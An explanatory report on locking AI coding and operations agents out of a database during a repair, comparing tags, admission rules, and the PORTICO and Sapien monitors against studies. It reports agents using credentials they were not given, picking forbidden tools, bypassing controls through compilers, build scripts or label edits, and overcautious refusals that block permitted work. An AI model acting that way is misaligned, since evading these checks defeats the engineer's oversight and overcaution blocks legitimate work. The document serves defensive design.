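Copying tags along with a snapshot doesn't keep them current, because a snapshot taken last night lacks a tag added today, and one taken today keeps its tag after the repair is finished. The shop could instead permanently record which database each copy came from, and keep current tags in one central register under the original database's name. Any tool that describes a copy would look up the original and show its current tag, so the agent would see the engineer's notice even on a snapshot taken before the notice was posted.

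This works only if every tool does the lookup. It also spreads the tag too widely, because a developer's test copy would show the notice even though no customer's order can reach the records through that copy. The tag's stated purpose helps an agent see that it can ignore the tag there.

Editing a label becomes riskier once other controls depend on it. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied automated data sharing between companies, where rules depend on how sensitive each field is. Of the 90 edits they tried, six only reclassified a field. All six changed who could access what without changing the text of the rules, so a checker that compared old and new rule texts let them through. Similarly, if the shop's platform refuses changes to any database with a maintenance tag, an agent that can edit tags can switch the refusal off. Lee and Lee conclude that an agent may draft the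 rules that bind it but must never put them into force.

### Admission rules and withdrawn credentials

An admission rule is a check that a platform runs before carrying out any request to create or change a resource, whichever account sent it. For the afternoon, the shop's rule could refuse any request to restore the orders data, promote the replica, import orders, change database accounts or move the traffic switch, unless it comes from the engineer. The rule also applies to the reconciler, so it would refuse these changes whether they were made by hand or through an edit in the configuration repository. It would not check customers' orders, however, because an order doesn't change any resource's settings.

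Withdrawing credentials closes the data plane to the agent if someone also closes its open connections. The agent may still find another credential. In Dhuri's test repositories, the coding agent OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, found an access token that its task didn't require. It used the token in all five runs without a rules file. In five runs with a rule against using credentials it had not been given, it tried to use the token once, and the filter blocked the attempt. Five runs are too few to show that the rule made the difference. Removing spare tokens from the repository would prevent the agent from using them whether or not the rule works.

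### Written limits against enforced ones

Lee and Lee also cite figures from Uppala's *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) on how often agents choose a forbidden tool from a long list. They give the rate as 48.5 to 68.5 percent "under prompt-only control", 4 to 37 percent with a list of permitted tools in the prompt, and zero when a filter removes the forbidden tools first. But they mislabel the first range, which comes from models given no guidance at all. The prompt-only condition was the one with the list of permitted tools, so written limits failed in 4 to 37 percent of tasks. Uppala's abstract makes this mistake easy because it attaches the higher range to models "explicitly instructed not to" use the tools.

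Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which the most suitable tool was always a forbidden one, and gave them to three models:

| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't pick a tool it never sees and the filter checks each call again. The other columns probably overstate the problem for current agents, because all three models are small or old and the test forced them to call some tool rather than decline. But the written list helped one model far more than another, so a company that relies on it would have to test each new model. Claims of authority were especially effective on Claude Haiku 4.5. When a task opened with something like "I'm the CFO", the model chose a forbidden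 tool in 22 percent of cases despite the list, and the colleague in the shop may sound just as authoritative.

Written notices appear to have worked much better in Dhuri's tests, which exposed three agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode, to four kinds of temptation in small projects. In one, a service refused the agent's request, while the documentation described an older route to the same result and marked it "do not use". Only two of 45 runs tried the older route, and a filter stopped one of those. Agents in the locked-file tests took a detour far more often. Dhuri's agents ran newer models, which may explain part of the gap, but the detours in the locked-file tests also carried no warning. If the notice made the difference, the engineer should tag the replica and the traffic switch as well as the database.

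Across the three kinds of temptation where the filter was running, agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. Because of the scripting error, both groups ran only with the filter on, so the comparison can't show how many agents would have succeeded without it. Five attempts are also too few to show whether the rules file helped.

Roy found gaps in enforced limits too. In Roy's project, a coding agent had to build a program without reading some of its source files, which the compiler did need to read. Roy checked fifteen routes to those files against two controls: permission rules that match the text of a command, and a sandbox that blocks file paths. Both controls covered two routes, the sandbox alone covered seven, and the permission rules alone covered one. Neither covered the remaining five, which ran through programs the agent was allowed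 to start, such as the compiler or a build script. Neither control could identify the program reading a file, which was the only difference between permitted and forbidden use. Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes and classified the rest from documentation and reasoning, so these counts are not a measured failure rate.

### PORTICO: access that ends with the subgoal

Companies often give an agent access to a resource for a whole task when the agent needs it for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which grants access for that step and revokes it afterwards.

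PORTICO is a reference monitor, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and decides on each call before it runs. It works from a contract, which lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may never use, what it may request later, and which events end each grant. A catalogue translates every call into the tool, the type of permission, the resource, the effect, the intent and the current phase of the work. PORTICO permits a call only if:

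no global rule forbids it AND the phase allows it AND (the agent had this access from the start OR a live grant covers it)

In one of the test tasks, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. Nothing in the contract allows this, so PORTICO refuses.
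3. It requests the second file, which the contract lists as available on request. PORTICO issues handles, which work like temporary passes for reading and editing that file.
4. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
5. PORTICO cancels the handles. If the agent tries to use one again, the call fails.

The agent can't influence these decisions by writing that it has finished or needs more time. PORTICO counts a test result only if it ran the test itself, and an approval only if it comes from an authenticated person. A person can also end a grant early. In the shop, the engineer's tag could trigger this for every grant on the orders database, including one an agent received that morning.

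To isolate the effect of revoking access, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never canceled them. Both versions completed the task in all 10 runs. The agent then tried to reread a file after its grant should have ended. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts, and the comparison version allowed all 10. In six further cases with a live model, involving file changes, version-control changes and network requests, PORTICO again blocked every attempt to reuse access that should have ended, and the comparison version blocked none.

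The clean split is expected, because the versions differed only in whether grants were canceled. It shows that the mechanism works, including on actions with side effects. The results don't measure how often an agent would reuse old access unprompted, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that they do.

The guarantee holds only if every call passes through PORTICO and PORTICO checks the handle immediately before the action takes effect. An agent that can reach the database through a connection PORTICO doesn't control isn't bound by its decisions. If PORTICO checks the handle too early, a call it approved at 13:59 could add an order after the engineer's lock goes on at 14:00.

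The second assumption is that the catalogue correctly describes what each call does. Suppose the shop's catalogue lists replica promotion as a change only to the replica. A rule that protects the order records won't block the promotion, because the catalogue doesn't list them as affected. PORTICO would apply the rule correctly, and the engineer would still lose her work. Whoever writes the catalogue has to trace each call's effects the way the engineer traced her routes.

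Both assumptions are less likely to hold for a general shell, the command line through which an agent can run almost any program. A tool that updates a customer's address has one effect that is easy to catalogue, but a shell command can start a script that edits files, contacts a server and starts another program, and only the first command passes through the monitor. PORTICO tries to extract the files, destinations and effects from each command, and refuses commands it can't classify unless somebody approves them. Santos-Grueiro checked this on the commands that agents used in the tests and makes no claim about shell commands in general. The general case is hard because, as Roy's compiler shows, the same program can be harmless or reveal a protected file depending on how the agent runs it.

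### Sapien: rules about the sequence of calls

PORTICO needs a person to write the contract. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. What the agent reads later can't change the policy, unless the user has asked it to follow instructions from elsewhere, such as an online to-do list.

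A Sapien policy is stateful, which means what the agent may do next depends on what it has already done and seen. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice from the supplier Acme, the policy can require it to look up the invoices first and then make one payment, to Acme, for an amount that appears in the results. An ordinary allowlist would have to permit the payment tool for any recipient and any amount.

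Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies against the worst case, an agent entirely under an attacker's control. They counted an attack as blocked only if the policy ruled out every sequence of calls that could achieve it. On AgentDojo, a set of short tasks, Sapien blocked 93 to 95 percent of attacks and allowlists blocked 83 to 87 percent. On the longer tasks of Toolathlon, where the attacks mostly used tools that the task itself needed, Sapien blocked 65 percent and allowlists 32 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Toolathlon result is closer to the shop's situation, because an agent that gets around a tag usually does so with tools it needs for its job.

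However, Sapien doesn't fully fit the engineer's problem, because its policies follow the intent of the user, who in the shop is the colleague. Given "get the checkout working by 15:00", a model could write a policy that follows the request faithfully and permits the agent to reconnect the checkout and store a test order. The engineer's tag isn't in the request, so the shop would need to add her restriction separately, as a rule that no task's policy can override.

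General-purpose tools are also a problem. Tiffany and colleagues blocked the tool that runs arbitrary Python code in all their Toolathlon tests, and Sapien's policies had to specify which shell commands the agent could run.

### Legitimate work that the controls block

On PORTICO's main coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed allowlist. Many failures came from grants that were too narrow or access that the contract gave the agent no way to request. Without grants, the success rate dropped to 21 percent. In extra tests on real software projects, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model when grants ended, and in all 42 when they didn't.

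Sapien reduced task completion less, by at most 5 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, but it lengthened the average Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds. Agents recovered from 84 percent of Toolathlon refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, refusals often blocked the one action that the task required, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed.

Crude rules also block harmless commands. Over seven weeks, Roy recorded 64 refused commands, 54 of which were chains in which only one part had broken a rule. The harness refused the whole chain, so a forbidden deletion could also stop the harmless build that followed it. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer reports that roughly 10 percent of its sessions included a refusal. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but does not say how many of the refusals were mistakes.

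### Forgotten locks and emergencies

If the engineer finishes at 15:40 and forgets to remove her locks before going home, the shop sells nothing all evening. Locks that opened automatically at 16:00 would prevent this, but if she were running late, they would let orders into half-sorted records.

In an invented example, a shop loses $2,000 in sales for each hour a lock is left on by mistake. People forget one lock in 50, for four hours on average, so forgotten locts cost an average of $160 per lock used. If an unlocked repair has a 5 percent chance of going wrong and would cost $2,000 to redo, each lock saves only $100 and isn't worth using. But if an alert goes to the engineer at 16:00, and to a deputy ten minutes later, the average delay might fall to half an hour. The average cost would then be $20 per lock, and locks would clearly be worth using. The timer should therefore start a phone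 call and leave the unlocking to a person.

Somebody also needs the power to override the lock in an emergency, for example if the repair matters far less than a day of lost sales. SLAC's procedure for an absent worker's lock is a good starting point, since it requires an attempt to reach the worker, a supervisor's agreement and a written record. In software, the override can be narrower than cutting off a physical lock. The deputy could grant one account the right to write orders for 30 minutes, much like a PORTICO grant, while the other locks stay on and the engineer gets a message. The agent may request the override but must not be able to approve it.

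The deputy has to read each override request, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, but people who almost always click "yes" may not notice a dangerous one. Override requests should be rare enough that the deputy can give each one full attention.

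### Keeping the boundary up to date

Roy's list of forbidden commands shows how much work a boundary can take. It protected only two locations, but over five weeks and four revisions it grew from 14 rules to 586. The first revision added 118 new command names, the next two added 13 and 4, and the last added none. The last revision still needed 30 more rules because Roy had blocked fifteen commands for a directory but forgotten to block them for a single file. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected locations. PORTICO's contracts seem more manageable, since eight templates cover its 70 test episodes, though Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long people take to write or review them.

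Suppliers can also change which tools an agent can reach. Many agents connect to outside tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that a company that accepts an MCP server usually accepts every tool the server offers, including those its operator adds later. The engineer could therefore lock every tool on the current list and miss one added the next day.

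Administrators can also misread the settings. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a company's allowlist of tool servers is only advisory until an administrator locks it, and even then it doesn't cover some built-in servers. A newer version of the program also stopped applying the allowlist to servers in the company's own central file. At companies that had used the list to block some of those servers, the blocked servers then loaded without notice. The engineer's test of the forbidden change is therefore worth repeating after every update.

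### Agents that stop too often

If every tag made every agent stop, people would soon remove the tags or tell their agents to ignore them. The right threshold for stopping to ask a person is hard to set in advance. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured when models hand a decision to a person and found large differences that neither size nor model family predicts. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, for example, were 38 percentage points apart. A company that switches to a larger version of the same model may find that the new model asks much more or much less often than the old one.

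Models that write the controls can also be too cautious. When the task was to carry out an emailed to-do list, the model that wrote one of Tiffany and colleagues' allowlists withheld the email tool because of the risk of leaks. The task failed because one item on the list required a reply. Sapien allowed email only to the person who had sent the list, so the agent could finish. This is a reason for the engineer to set precise limits. For example, writing "Reports from the standby are fine" saves the accounts department a phone call.

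### Better-trained agents or better locks

The argument for training is that it can cover what locks can't. An agent that understands why the engineer wants the records left unchanged can refuse a route that nobody has identified, and it can tell the sales report from the replica promotion without a rule for either. Locks work badly when the harm depends on what some content means. Of the Toolathlon attacks that Sapien failed to block, 84 percent depended on meaning, such as that of the text the agent wrote into a file. Lee and Lee found the same limit when they protected confidential fields. The fields reached the model in all 105 cases with only a written duty and in none with an enforced rule. But when the confidential values appeared outside the named fields, they were exposed despite the enforced rule in all 7 cases.

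Training has a different weakness because small failure rates add up. If an agent bypasses a tag in one task out of 100, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 200 tasks is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Training also doesn't help with an agent whose tools never show it the tag, or with the import job, which isn't an agent. A lock on the write role stops all three cases, and it keeps working when the company changes models.

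Locks are therefore the better choice when the damage is hard to undo, the holder can name the isolating points, and many people and programs could cause the effect. The engineer's deletions meet all three conditions. A good tag and a well-trained agent are enough for work that is easy to repeat, such as rebuilding a report.

Products increasingly combine fixed rules with a classifier. Claude Code applies a company's fixed rules first, then passes the remaining actions to the classifier, which weighs each one in context. OpenAI's session monitor could add a third check if it also received the text of the tag.

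Even with all three locks on, the shop will need an agent with good judgment. The agent could still put new orders in a small separate database, which would break no lock but would keep those orders out of the records. That is a fair solution only if the agent tells the engineer, and none of the locks can make it do so.
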